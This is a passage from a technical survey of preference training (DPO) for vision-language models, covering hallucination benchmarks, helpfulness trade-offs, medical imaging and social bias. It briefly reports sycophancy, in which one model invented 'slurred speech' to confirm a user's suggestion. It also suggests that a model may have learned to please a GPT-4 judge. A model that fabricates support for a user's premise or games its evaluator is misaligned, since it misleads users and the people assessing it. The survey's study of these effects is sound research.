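LLaVA-Critic is much closer to the reward model of RLHF. Xiong and colleagues built it by fine-tuning LLaVA-OneVision on 113,000 judgements. Most were scores GPT-4o gave to single answers. The rest were comparisons, about 25,000 based on GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback and 15,000 on human preferences.

They then used the critic to improve LLaVA-OneVision in three rounds of DPO. In each round, the latest model wrote five answers to every prompt. The critic compared every pair of answers in both orders, for 20 comparisons per prompt, because the order can affect the verdict. The best and worst answers overall formed the preference pair. The researchers estimate that three rounds with GPT-4o as the judge would have cost about $690.

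On 2,000 comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter critic agreed with people in 72.2% of the cases without ties. GPT-4o reached 73.4%, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B without the critic training reached 64.0%. Even the two better judges disagreed with people on more than a quarter of these pairs, so a dataset they label will contain many pairs a person would have reversed.

The trained critic also added less than one might expect. The table shows the results of the three rounds for LLaVA-OneVision-7B with different judges.

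| Judge | LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | MMHal-Bench rating |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 90.7 | 3.19 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B itself | 98.6 | 3.79 |
| Reward model from Sun and colleagues' RLHF work | 97.5 | 4.01 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 100.3 | 3.91 |

When the original model was the judge, the gains on both tests were more than four fifths of those with the critic. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require training a scorer, at least for a model already this capable.

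### Which sources contain a scorer

Of the sources discussed here, only RLHF-V, POVID and BDHS build their pairs without scoring answers for quality. The others score answers with a general model, a formula or a network trained for the purpose.

| Source | Place of the scorer | Errors that can enter the training |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | Absent; people write the corrections | Mistakes that annotators overlook |
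| POVID | Absent; GPT-4V writes the errors | Mistakes in the existing answers; errors the model would never make |
| BDHS | Absent; the masked model writes the errors | Mistakes in the existing answers; completions that happen to be true |
| VLFeedback | Outside the loop; GPT-4V grades answers | GPT-4V's misreadings and its taste in style |
| RLAIF-V | Outside the loop; another multimodal model checks claims | False claims that the checker accepts |
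| OPA-DPO | GPT-4V rates sentences beforehand, and its ratings weight the loss | Wrong corrections; mistakes in the RLAIF-V answers |
| CHAIR-DPO | Outside the loop; a detector and a formula | Objects the detector misses; a preference for saying less |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues' classifier | A reward model in function, trained on labels from the language model DeepSeek-V3 | Mistakes in those labels |
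| LLaVA-Critic | A reward model under another name, used between rounds | Preferences taken over from GPT-4o and GPT-4V |
| MM-RLHF with MM-DPO | An openly named reward model, whose scores weight the loss | Too little weight for pairs that it misjudges |

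## How much does hallucination fall, and what happens to general helpfulness?

DPO usually improves hallucination scores, but how much they improve and how much other abilities suffer depend heavily on the preference pairs. A score can improve because the model recognises more of what is in the image, because it becomes more cautious and leaves out or denies whatever it is unsure of, or because it writes less.

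Coverage, the share of objects in an image that the model mentions, helps distinguish better recognition from caution and shorter answers. Better recognition reduces the share of named objects that are absent from the image without lowering coverage. Caution also reduces that share, but it lowers coverage. Shorter answers lower coverage too, but the error rate per object stays roughly the same.

### One model, three datasets

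Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with ordinary DPO on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, then repeated the runs with 5,000 random pairs from each dataset. The hallucination rating below comes from MMHALBench-V, whose judge is given the image. LLaVA-Bench is short for LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild, the conversation test, and MM-Vet tests knowledge and visual reasoning. The recall figures are percentages for COCO photographs.

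| Training pairs | Hallucination rating | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 86.40 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| VLFeedback, 80,000 | 2.99 | 81.84 | 90.55 | 43.85 | 66.67 |
| POVID, 17,000 | 3.07 | 88.09 | 78.05 | 40.60 | 73.48 |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | 3.26 | 83.86 | 70.58 | 37.16 | 64.26 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 3.00 | 86.31 | 83.10 | 43.21 | 68.03 |
| POVID, 5,000 | 2.93 | 88.18 | 81.89 | 43.39 | 71.80 |
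| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 3.35 | 84.39 | 72.09 | 39.72 | 64.68 |

All six runs improved the hallucination rating, but none improved every score. RLHF-V gave the largest improvement but also the largest losses on other scores. With the full dataset, LLaVA-Bench fell by 10 points and MM-Vet by almost 7. Recall also fell, so part of the improvement probably came from less complete answers.

POVID seems to improve how well the model perceives images, because its POPE score and recall both rose. But its training images and the images in both tests come from COCO, so the gain may be smaller on other images.

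Training on VLFeedback raised the model's LLaVA-Bench score above 88.35, the score of the 34-billion-parameter model in the same family without that training. GPT-4 usually judges that benchmark, and GPT-4V ranked the answers in VLFeedback, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4 models rate highly. Its POPE score fell by 4.6 points.

More preference pairs did not reliably reduce hallucination. With 16 times as much VLFeedback data, the rating stayed the same, while the changes in LLaVA-Bench and POPE became much larger. With more POVID data, the rating rose slightly and MM-Vet fell by almost 3 points. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that these datasets lack the specialised knowledge MM-Vet requires, and that a small dataset does less harm because it leaves the model closer to its starting point.

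Some of the differences are noise. The two RLHF-V runs shared most of their pairs, yet their MM-Vet scores differ by 2.6 points. The paper also gives two LLaVA-Bench scores for the untrained model, 80.85 and 78.96. POVID's small loss on LLaVA-Bench could therefore be chance, but RLHF-V's loss is far too large to be.

A further experiment suggests that the loss came from the RLHF-V answers rather than from the drop in hallucination. The researchers kept the RLHF-V prompts but had the model write new answers during training, with LLaVA-1.6-34B choosing the better ones. The hallucination rating was 3.27, almost the same as with the human corrections, but the LLaVA-Bench score fell only to 79.66 and recall stayed at 68.13. The corrected answers had come from other models, so ordinary DPO may have taught the model their plainer style along with the corrections.

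### Losses on general tests

*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), named after its modified version of DPO, reports a similar trade-off in three base models. Its main dataset, BPO, has 180,000 pairs. The rejected answers contain errors that a language model inserted, or come from a model that had only a weakened view of the image. In the table, GQA tests reasoning about scenes through short-answer questions, and SEED-Bench uses multiple-choice questions. The AMBER figures are percentages.

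| Model and training | AMBER, answers with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | LLaVA-Bench | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 | 51.0 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| with DPO | 35.7 | 58.4 | 70.5 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| with DA-DPO | 28.0 | 57.4 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 33.9 | 52.4 | 71.2 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| with DPO | 45.7 | 61.9 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 53.5 |
| with DA-DPO | 32.2 | 59.0 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
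| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.4 | 74.8 | 80.0 | 59.6 | 75.8 |
| with DPO | 59.0 | 66.5 | 72.9 | 55.0 | 73.7 |
| with DA-DPO | 51.8 | 64.1 | 73.7 | 59.2 | 75.6 |

Ordinary DPO lowered GQA and SEED-Bench scores for all three models. Answer format could explain part of the GQA loss, since a model that has learned to answer in full sentences can lose points on a test that expects one or two words. The 17-point loss for LLaVA-1.5-7B also seems specific to the model Qiu and colleagues evaluated, which the BPO team had published. When Qiu and colleagues ran DPO themselves, GQA fell only to 59.8 with 10,000 VLFeedback pairs and to 60.7 with 10,000 human-labelled pairs.

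Accuracy at reading text in images may fall more. In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained models on 8,000 samples, some of them about text in photographs. DPO lowered accuracy on KIE-HVQA, a test of reading text, from 43.5% to 29.0%, but lowered it by only 0.9 points each on two broader tests, MMBench and MMMU. Their own method, OPPO, trains the model to assign a higher probability to a correct answer when the relevant part of the image is clearer. It still lowered KIE-HVQA accuracy by 12 points. The researchers suspect that the models became worse at following the benchmark's long instructions, which would make this a loss of general ability rather than visual perception.

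### Do easy pairs cause the damage?

Qiu and colleagues blame easy pairs, in which the rejected answer is obviously wrong. They set aside a tenth of the data, sorted it by estimated difficulty and tracked the implicit rewards during training. The easiest quarter gained much higher rewards than the hardest quarter, which they interpret as overfitting. But overfitting usually means that a model gets worse on new examples, and here the rewards kept rising on easy pairs that the model had not trained on. The measurement shows only that the model learned easy distinctions faster.

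Their method estimates difficulty with two existing models. CLIP measures how well each answer matches the image, and a multimodal model calculates how probable each answer is. For each pair, the researchers subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen one's and convert the gap to a number between 0 and 1. If $c$ and $g$ are the converted gaps from CLIP and the multimodal model, and $a_c$ and $a_g$ are the shares of pairs that the two models rank correctly, then

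$$\hat\beta=1+\frac{a_c\,c+a_g\,g}{a_c+a_g},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DA\text{-}DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\hat\beta\,\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the ordinary DPO margin. The multiplier is close to 1 for the hardest pairs and 2 for the easiest. With the paper's $\beta=0.2$, the effective $\beta$ therefore runs from 0.2 to 0.4.

This gives easy pairs more weight than hard ones early in training and less only later. At the start, the easiest pair has a weight of 0.2 in the training update and the hardest has 0.1. The easiest pair's weight falls below the hardest's only when the chosen answer's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by more than about 4.4. At a difference of 10, the weights are 0.007 for the easiest pair and 0.024 for the hardest. MM-DPO also raises $\beta$ for clear-cut pairs, but its developers wanted to give those pairs more weight.

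DA-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on most tests. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, 28.0% of its AMBER answers contained a hallucination, compared with 35.7% for DPO, and its coverage was only one point lower. DA-DPO's rate was also lower with the VLFeedback pairs, at 29.7% compared with 34.5%.

The reason for the improvement is less certain. Deleting the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the BPO pairs raised GQA to between 53 and 56 but lowered SEED-Bench to between 50 and 52, so easy pairs can't be the only problem. Qiu and colleagues argue that deletion also removes useful variety. They also split the data into quarters by difficulty and ran DPO on one quarter at a time. When they used CLIP to estimate difficulty, 52.7% of Object HalBench descriptions contained a hallucination after training on the easiest quarter and 41.3% after training on the hardest. When they used the multimodal model instead, the rates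 were almost equal, at 46.3% and 46.7%.

DA-DPO also raises the average $\beta$ by about half, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. This could preserve general ability whether or not the method has identified the right pairs.

### Fewer errors or fewer objects?

In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary DPO seems to have done little to reduce hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B and to have worsened it in the 13-billion-parameter version. But both models began to mention more of what was in the image, which can raise the share of answers with a hallucination even when the model becomes more accurate.

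The rough calculation made earlier for Bunny, which treats errors on different objects as independent, can separate the two effects. If each named object has a probability $p$ of being absent, a description of $n$ objects contains at least one error with probability $h=1-(1-p)^n$. AMBER measures both $p$ and $h$, so

$$n=\frac{\log(1-h)}{\log(1-p)}$$

Before DPO, 7.8% of the objects LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned were hallucinated, and 36.4% of its descriptions contained at least one hallucination. If errors are independent, these rates imply 5.6 objects per description. After DPO, the rates were 5.5% and 35.7%, which imply 7.8 objects per description. At the old error rate per object, 47% of descriptions with 7.8 objects would have contained a hallucination.

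The table applies this calculation to six models. It adds results from Zou and colleagues and from *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives the hallucination rate expected if only the number of objects had changed.

| Model and study | Answers with a hallucination, before and after DPO | Estimated objects named, before and after | Expected from number of objects alone |
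|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qiu and colleagues | 36.4%, 35.7% | 5.6, 7.8 | 47% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qiu and colleagues | 33.9%, 45.7% | 5.6, 8.9 | 48% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qiu and colleagues | 70.4%, 59.0% | 13.9, 11.1 | 62% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Zou and colleagues | 49.7%, 38.3% | 7.5, 7.5 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zou and colleagues | 21.1%, 20.5% | 5.0, 5.1 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Zhang and colleagues | 44.4%, 22.6% | 7.0, 4.4 | 31% |

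LLaVA-NeXT is the clearest case of a model getting better at recognising what is in an image. Its hallucination rate fell by 11 points, although its descriptions named as many objects as before and coverage barely changed (61.1% before, 61.2% after). More cautious or shorter descriptions would not produce that result. LLaVA-1.5-7B also improved, although its headline rate doesn't show it.

LLaVA-OneVision's drop in hallucination is less impressive than it looks, because naming fewer objects would account for about 70% of it. Its coverage also fell by 8 points. The same BPO pairs thus lengthened LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and shortened OneVision's, perhaps because the chosen answers were between the two models' usual descriptions in length.

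Naming fewer objects would also account for nearly two thirds of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's drop. Zhang and colleagues trained it on RLHF-V data, which had also lowered recall in Amirloo and colleagues' experiments. They don't report coverage, so the estimate is hard to check, but the results on AMBER's yes/no questions also suggest that the model became more cautious. DPO lowered overall accuracy from 90.0% to 86.2%, but raised F1 on the questions whose correct answer is "no" from 86.0% to 88.9%. Zhang and colleagues' own method had a similar effect, and they attribute its lower accuracy to the model being more cautious and saying "yes" less often.

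Some evidence suggests that a model can become more accurate without a better encoder. Zou and colleagues found that models often attended to the right part of the image even when their answers were wrong. When they enlarged the parts that LLaVA-1.5 had attended to, its accuracy on TextVQA rose from 49.3% to 58.1% without further training. They conclude that the model had encoded the evidence but relied on it too little. But enlarging a region can also make small print legible, so some of the errors may have occurred because the encoder couldn't make out the text.

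### Newer base models

Zou and colleagues' results suggest that the gains shrink as base models improve. With the same 8,000 samples, DPO lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER by 23% in relative terms for LLaVA-NeXT, but by only 3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model. The other methods also had small effects on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose rate fell from 21.1% before training to 20.8% with mDPO, 20.3% with CHiP and 19.2% with OPPO.

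The paper also reports a drop for LLaVA-1.5, from 40.4% to 34.5%, but this comparison is doubtful. The 2024 mDPO paper reports the same 34.5%, but its score for the untrained model was 34.7%. Three of the AMBER results for mDPO also match that paper, although Zou and colleagues say they re-evaluated all the baselines. If they took these figures from the mDPO paper, most of the apparent drop is the difference between the two papers' scores for the untrained model, 40.4% and 34.7%.

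Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that DPO can still change a recent model a great deal. After DPO, Qwen2.5-VL-3B named fewer objects, and the share of those objects that were absent from the image fell from 8.0% to 5.7%. However, its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose slightly, from 49% to 52%. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models belong to the same generation, so the room left for improvement may matter more than a model's age. The two experiments also used different training data and settings, and neither included the newer Qwen3-VL. VIGIL's gain over DPO was at least as large for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL as for the 7-billion one.

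The evidence of shrinking gains is stronger for general helpfulness. DPO with the BPO pairs changed the LLaVA-Bench score by +6.7 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, +2.9 for LLaVA-1.5-13B and −7.1 for LLaVA-OneVision, which had started highest. This suggests that a fixed set of answers can help a weak model but hold back a stronger one. Results on MM-Vet are similar. POVID found that preference data improved LLaVA-1.5 on this test, while none of Amirloo and colleagues' three datasets improved LLaVA-1.6.

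### Medical images and the comparison with supervised fine-tuning

A gain over the original model doesn't show that the preferences caused it, since further training on good answers might have worked just as well. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*. They sampled 10,000 instructions from the training data of each of two medical models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, and used the same instructions for supervised fine-tuning and for nine variants of DPO.

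On questions about X-rays, scans and tissue slides, LLaVA-Med's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 41.0% with supervised fine-tuning and to 39.0–42.0% with DPO. HuatuoGPT-Vision's rose from 49.1% to 51.9% with supervised fine-tuning and to 49.6–53.2% with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use rejected answers, so most of the gain didn't depend on them.

The results for free descriptions varied more. Kim and colleagues split each reference description into single statements and had a language model judge whether the tested model's answer supported or contradicted each one. The simplest variant built its preference pairs as POVID does, with GPT-4o writing errors into the reference answer. On 164 images from a medical question bank, it raised LLaVA-Med's share of supported statements from 9.1% to 12.2% and lowered its share of contradicted ones from 19.6% to 13.9%. Saying less could not alone explain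 both changes. But on chest X-ray reports, the same training lowered the share of supported statements from 15.8% to 11.0%, about as much as supervised fine-tuning did. Only two of the nine variants made LLaVA-Med's reports more complete.

Two experts assessed 40 image captions and 40 X-ray reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. They counted a misreading of the image as severe if it could seriously mislead a diagnosis. MMedPO, a method designed for medicine, also compares the original image with a copy in which noise covers the relevant region.

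| Training | Captions, severe errors | Captions, minor errors | Reports, severe errors | Reports, minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 15.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| DPO with written-in errors | 50.0% | 30.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| MMedPO | 67.5% | 17.5% | 60.0% | 35.0% |

With written-in errors, DPO cut the number of captions with a severe error from 33 to 20 out of 40, a drop that chance would not easily produce. This is the study's best evidence for preference training, because supervised fine-tuning had no such effect. But only eight captions were free of misreadings after training, up from four.

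Some of the remaining errors were vague descriptions, such as "right lung" where the reference had "right lower lobe". The experts counted 9 such cases in the reports before training, 22 after DPO and 24 after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning made the reports about as vague as DPO did but left far more severe errors, so vagueness alone doesn't explain DPO's advantage.

Kim and colleagues also built new pairs around the mistakes the experts had found. In each pair, the rejected answer changed one detail, for example from "right" to "left", and the rejected image differed in the same detail. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on the medical questions rose to 45.5% with ordinary DPO, 3.5 points above the best of the nine earlier variants. Training with only the image comparison gave 45.6% and combining the two gave 45.4%, so the choice of pairs evidently mattered more than the choice of loss.

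DPO may have a clearer advantage where good reference answers are scarce. In *MCM-DPO*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 202,000 image descriptions, many of them careless, that social media users had written for blind readers. Adding DPO on about 8,000 preference pairs improved the results. But the DPO stage also used new data, so the comparison is less strict than Kim and colleagues'.

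### Models that also generate images

Some models generate images as well as read them, so preference training for one ability could harm the other. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, tested this on Janus-Pro, whose language model generates each image as 576 tokens. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 1,300 pairs of answers about photographs. Its score for covering the content of human captions rose from 2.49 to 2.75 out of 6, and its generated images matched their prompts about as well as before.

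The answers had also grown by 17% on average, from 54 to 63 words. Rao and Rachuri removed the parts of the score that directly reward length and still found an 8% improvement, from 1.93 to 2.09. They attribute 58% of the original gain to better content and 42% to length. The 58% is probably too high, because even under the corrected score, a longer answer has more chances to match a word in the captions. On 500 short-answer questions, where length hardly matters, accuracy rose only from 82.7% to 83.4%, which could be chance.

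The hallucination test could not show whether training reduced hallucination, because Janus-Pro answered "no" to practically every POPE-style question both before and after training. As a result, it never invented an object but also failed to recognise any that were present.

Rao and Rachuri found that DPO on pairs of images did not improve image generation. The loss ended at 0.691, barely below the 0.693 at which every DPO run begins, so the model had learned almost nothing from the pairs. They argue that image quality depends on all the tokens together, which a sum of token probabilities captures poorly. But they had at most 288 pairs, so a larger dataset might still work.

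Training on both tasks at once also erased the gain in understanding, returning the score to 2.49. An image has many more tokens than an answer, and image pairs affected the shared parameters about 14 times as strongly as answer pairs. Giving the answers more weight raised the score only to between 2.50 and 2.53, compared with 2.75 from training on answers alone.

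## Does it reduce bias?

Some evidence suggests that preference training reduces language-prior bias, in which a model answers from the text when it should rely on the image. Much less is known about social bias. Only one study discussed here ran DPO on chat models that describe people, and it covered one kind of stereotype in two small models.

### Rejected answers written without the image

According to *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026), multimodal models show little language-prior bias before supervised fine-tuning, when they mostly produce short descriptive phrases. DPO normally uses the fine-tuned model as its reference, so the penalty for moving away from the reference also preserves the bias unless the preference pairs counter it.

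*Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (2025) builds preference pairs to reduce bias, using a method called NaPO. As in BDHS, a model writes the rejected answer with the image masked, so if asked the colour of a green banana, it will probably say "yellow". NaPO also makes rejected answers with the question masked, to discourage answers that describe the image but ignore what the user asked.

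Some of these labels are wrong. If the banana in the picture is yellow, the answer written without the image is correct, but training still treats it as the worse one. NaPO therefore replaces the DPO loss with a family of losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_q=\frac{1-\sigma(\Delta)^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

Here $\Delta$ is the DPO margin. As $q$ approaches zero, the formula becomes $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, the ordinary DPO loss. At $q=1$ it becomes $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, the mean absolute error, which is less sensitive to wrong labels. NaPO adjusts the balance between the two according to an estimate of how noisy the data are.

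In the gradient of the loss, each pair has a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\Delta)\,\sigma(\Delta)^q$. If the other training pairs have taught the model to rank the yellow-banana pair against its label, with a margin of −3, the DPO loss ($q=0$) gives this pair a weight of 0.95, almost twice the 0.5 that every pair has at the start. With $q=1$ its weight is 0.045, down from 0.25 at the start, so the wrong label has little effect. However, setting $q=1$ also reduces the weight of correctly labelled pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and these may well include pairs that contradict a strong language prior.

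### Testing whether the image overrides common sense

The NaPO experiments compare the method with DPO and mDPO on VLind-Bench, a test of language-prior bias. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark from 302 situations that contradict common sense, such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword, and used an image generator to illustrate them. For that picture, the model must judge the true statement that the statue is holding a sword and the false statement that it is holding a torch. It passes only if it gets both right.

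A model can fail for reasons other than its language prior, so three simpler tests come first. One checks whether the model has learned that the real statue holds a torch. Another checks whether it can recognise the objects in the strange picture. The third gives the model a written description of the scene along with the picture, to test whether it will accept a statement that contradicts common sense at all. The "pipeline score" counts only cases where the model passed all three. Plain accuracy counts every case, and random guessing would score 25%.

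| Model | Common-sense test | Object test | Language-prior test, pipeline score | Language-prior test, plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 96.0 | 89.8 | 89.4 |
| OmniLMM-12B, trained with RLHF-V | 88.1 | 97.7 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 94.4 | 95.7 | 58.6 | 46.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.9 | 92.1 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with RLAIF-V | 17.9 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 35.7 |

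Lee and colleagues conclude that RLHF-V-style preference training reduces reliance on the language prior. OmniLMM did much better than a LLaVA model six times its size, but the two also differ in their language models and training data. OmniLMM's results were also uneven, with scores of 99.0% on what animals and people eat and 0% on which of two things is heavier.

LLaVA-1.5-7B is the only model in the table with results before and after preference training, and its zeros are suspicious. Every test pairs a true statement with a false one, so a model that always answers "true" would fail them all, even when asked whether there is an umbrella in the picture. So would a model that ignores the required answer format. The rise to 35.7% may therefore mean that RLAIF-V trained the model to answer "false" sometimes. Even after training, the model passed the object test in only 8.3% of cases, so its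 pipeline score is based on at most a twelfth of the benchmark.

The NaPO paper reports that its method reduces both language-prior bias and hallucination, but its VLind-Bench comparison uses plain accuracy. A model could score higher on that measure by becoming more likely to answer "false", or to contradict common sense, without making better use of the image.

### Why rewarding accuracy need not reward fairness

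Neither VLind-Bench nor the hallucination benchmarks cover social bias. Suppose a photograph shows a woman in hospital scrubs, and a model gives two descriptions: "A nurse with a stethoscope stands beside a bed" and "A woman in scrubs with a stethoscope stands beside a bed." Both name the same objects correctly, so both have a CHAIR score of zero, and CHAIR-DPO would discard the pair as a tie. A judge that checks every claim might reject "nurse", because scrubs don't show a person's occupation, but one that rewards specific detail might prefer the first description.

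Even a judge that always prefers the cautious answer may leave the stereotype in place. Suppose that the reference model describes the woman as a nurse 60% of the time, a doctor 15% and a hospital worker 25%. For a man in the same scene, it says doctor 60% of the time and nurse 15%. Let "hospital worker" have a reward 0.2 higher than the other two answers, with $\beta=0.1$. The best model then multiplies the probability of "hospital worker" by $e^2\approx7.4$ and rescales:

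| Answer | Woman, before | Woman, after | Man, before | Man, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 60% | 23% | 15% | 6% |
| Doctor | 15% | 6% | 60% | 23% |
| Hospital worker | 25% | 71% | 25% | 71% |

The model guesses less often, but it still calls the woman a nurse four times as often as a doctor. The reward is the same for "nurse" and "doctor", so their ratio remains the same as in the reference model.

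Teaching the model to use the image doesn't solve this either. The model calls a green banana yellow because it ignores the picture, but it changes its answer from "nurse" to "doctor" because it responds to the person's gender in the picture. These stereotyped answers would pass a simple test of image use. An image preference term could strengthen the stereotype. If the chosen answer says "nurse" and the wrong image shows the same scene with a man, the loss falls when "nurse" becomes less likely given the image of the man.

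A counterfactual pair of photographs, identical except for the person's gender, can supply the missing information. Suppose a badge in both photographs reads "Doctor", so that "doctor" is the chosen answer and "nurse" the rejected one for both. If the reference model chose "doctor" for 20% of the women and 80% of the men in such pairs, a reward lead of 0.5 would raise these figures to 97% and 99.8%, shrinking the gap from 60 points to less than three. The pairs also teach the model to rely on the badge rather than gender, which photographs of male doctors and female nurses could not do.

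Without the badge, neither occupation is the right answer. Developers can make "hospital worker" the chosen answer for both photographs, but the table above shows that this alone may leave a difference between the model's answers to the two. Removing that difference would require a loss term that compares the answers and penalises the difference. Ordinary DPO has no such term because each preference pair concerns a single image.

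This is fairness between groups of people. A method called φ-DPO also aims at "fairness", but between tasks. It is meant to stop a model from doing well on some tasks at the expense of others.

### Training against stereotypes about disability

For text, developers have tried to reduce bias directly by writing pairs in which the rejected answer is biased. In *BiasDPO*, Allam (2024) applied DPO to such pairs to reduce gender, racial and religious bias in Phi-2, a small language model.

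Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, did something similar with images. They asked 15 models to describe the person in each of 200 synthetic photographs. They repeated the request nine times, adding each time that the person might have a particular kind of disability, such as a hearing impairment or a mental health disorder. The photograph didn't change and showed no sign of the disability, so a faithful description should have stayed much the same.

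Many descriptions changed. In one example, the first description placed a person at a tidy desk in a "calm, professional workspace", and the second called them "seemingly withdrawn and tense". A language model compared each pair and marked the second description if it added guesses about the person's abilities or inner state. It marked 94% of the descriptions from Gemma-3-4B, 31% from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 25% from InternVL3-2B. GPT-4o's rate was 3%, but it had refused or partly refused 42% of the requests. Open stereotyping, such as calling someone inspiring for doing an ordinary job, was much rarer, appearing in 1.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's descriptions and 0.2% of InternVL3-2B's.

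Panda and colleagues used 1,045 COCO photographs that each showed one person for the DPO training. If the judge marked the description that followed the mention of a disability, they used it as the rejected answer and the neutral description of the same photograph as the chosen one. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B and report that DPO substantially reduced the unsupported guesses and eliminated stereotyping and pitying language.

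These two models had produced few stereotypes to begin with, so eliminating them was a small change. Much of the benefit was also possible without training. When the researchers told the models to be factual and avoid assumptions, unsupported guesses fell to 4.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1.9% for InternVL3-2B, and stereotyping fell to zero. They report that DPO did better and gave steadier results, but it could improve on the instruction by less than five percentage points on this benchmark.

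The chosen descriptions never take the disability into account, so the training could also teach a model to ignore what users say about it. That would be a mistake if the photograph showed a wheelchair and the user asked about access to a building. The benchmark can't detect this, because no disability is visible in its photographs.

In this experiment, the social bias is also a kind of hallucination, because the image doesn't support the added claims. A judge that checks every statement against the photograph would reject "withdrawn and tense" for the same reason it would reject an invented dog. Preference training for accuracy may therefore reduce some stereotypes even when it doesn't target them. It is less likely to help when the bias is in which details the model includes. Panda and colleagues found, for example, that models' descriptions were most speculative for white men and closest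 to visible facts for Black women. Checking each statement would catch the speculation, but not a tendency to describe one group in less detail.

### Agreeing with the user

The disability experiment also comes close to testing sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user says or seems to believe. The user only suggests that the person may have an impairment, and the model supplies evidence for it. When told that a man in a photograph might have a speech impairment, one model wrote that his "slurred speech" proved it.

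The false-premise questions in MMHal-Bench test something similar, and mDPO improved Bunny's answers to them far more than ordinary DPO did. But neither experiment tested the more familiar form of sycophancy, in which a model gives in when a user disputes a correct answer.

It is easy to construct a preference pair that discourages a model from giving in to a user who is wrong. Suppose the model correctly says that a car park contains no dog, and the user insists that there is one. The chosen answer maintains that there is no dog, and the rejected answer agrees with the user. But if all the pairs looked like this, the model could lower the loss by always contradicting the user. The data would also need photographs in which the model had missed a dog and the user was right, so that the model could tell who was right only from the image.

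### Balancing the people in generated images

The balanced preference loss comes closer to penalising a difference between groups directly, although it applies to models that generate images. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, developed it for requests such as "a photo of a nurse", which leave gender and race open. They wanted the model to give equal odds to images of different groups. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are images of a male and a female nurse, the loss is

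$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bal}}=\log\left[1+\left(\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_1\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_2\mid x)}\right)-\frac12\right)^2\right],\qquad \mathrm{odds}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The loss is zero when the odds are equal and grows as either image becomes more likely than the other. It doesn't label either image as chosen or rejected and needs no reference model, so it is less like DPO than its name suggests.

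The researchers generated 10,000 sets of six images with a separate image generator. Each set had one image each of a man, a woman, a white person, a Black person, an Asian person and an Indian person, all in the same occupation. They first fine-tuned the model VILA-U on these images and then added the balanced loss. To test the model, they generated 160 images for each of 50 occupations and used a classifier to label the gender and race of the people shown. They measured bias as the average difference between the groups' shares of the images. A gender score of 0.89 means about 94% of the images for a typical occupation show the same gender.

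Each column below comes from a separate training run aimed at the type of bias in its heading. The last column covers combinations of gender and race.

| Method | Gender bias | Race bias | Combined bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Prompt that asks for diversity | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on balanced images | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning, then balanced loss | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

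Nearly all of the improvement came from the balanced images. Compared with fine-tuning alone, adding the preference loss lowered gender bias by 0.02 but raised race bias by 0.03. The form of the loss may be part of the reason, because its gradient almost vanishes when the imbalance is extreme. At odds of 1,000 to 1, the gradient is about 110 times smaller than at 3 to 1. The loss therefore works best on models that are already fairly balanced, which have little bias left to remove.

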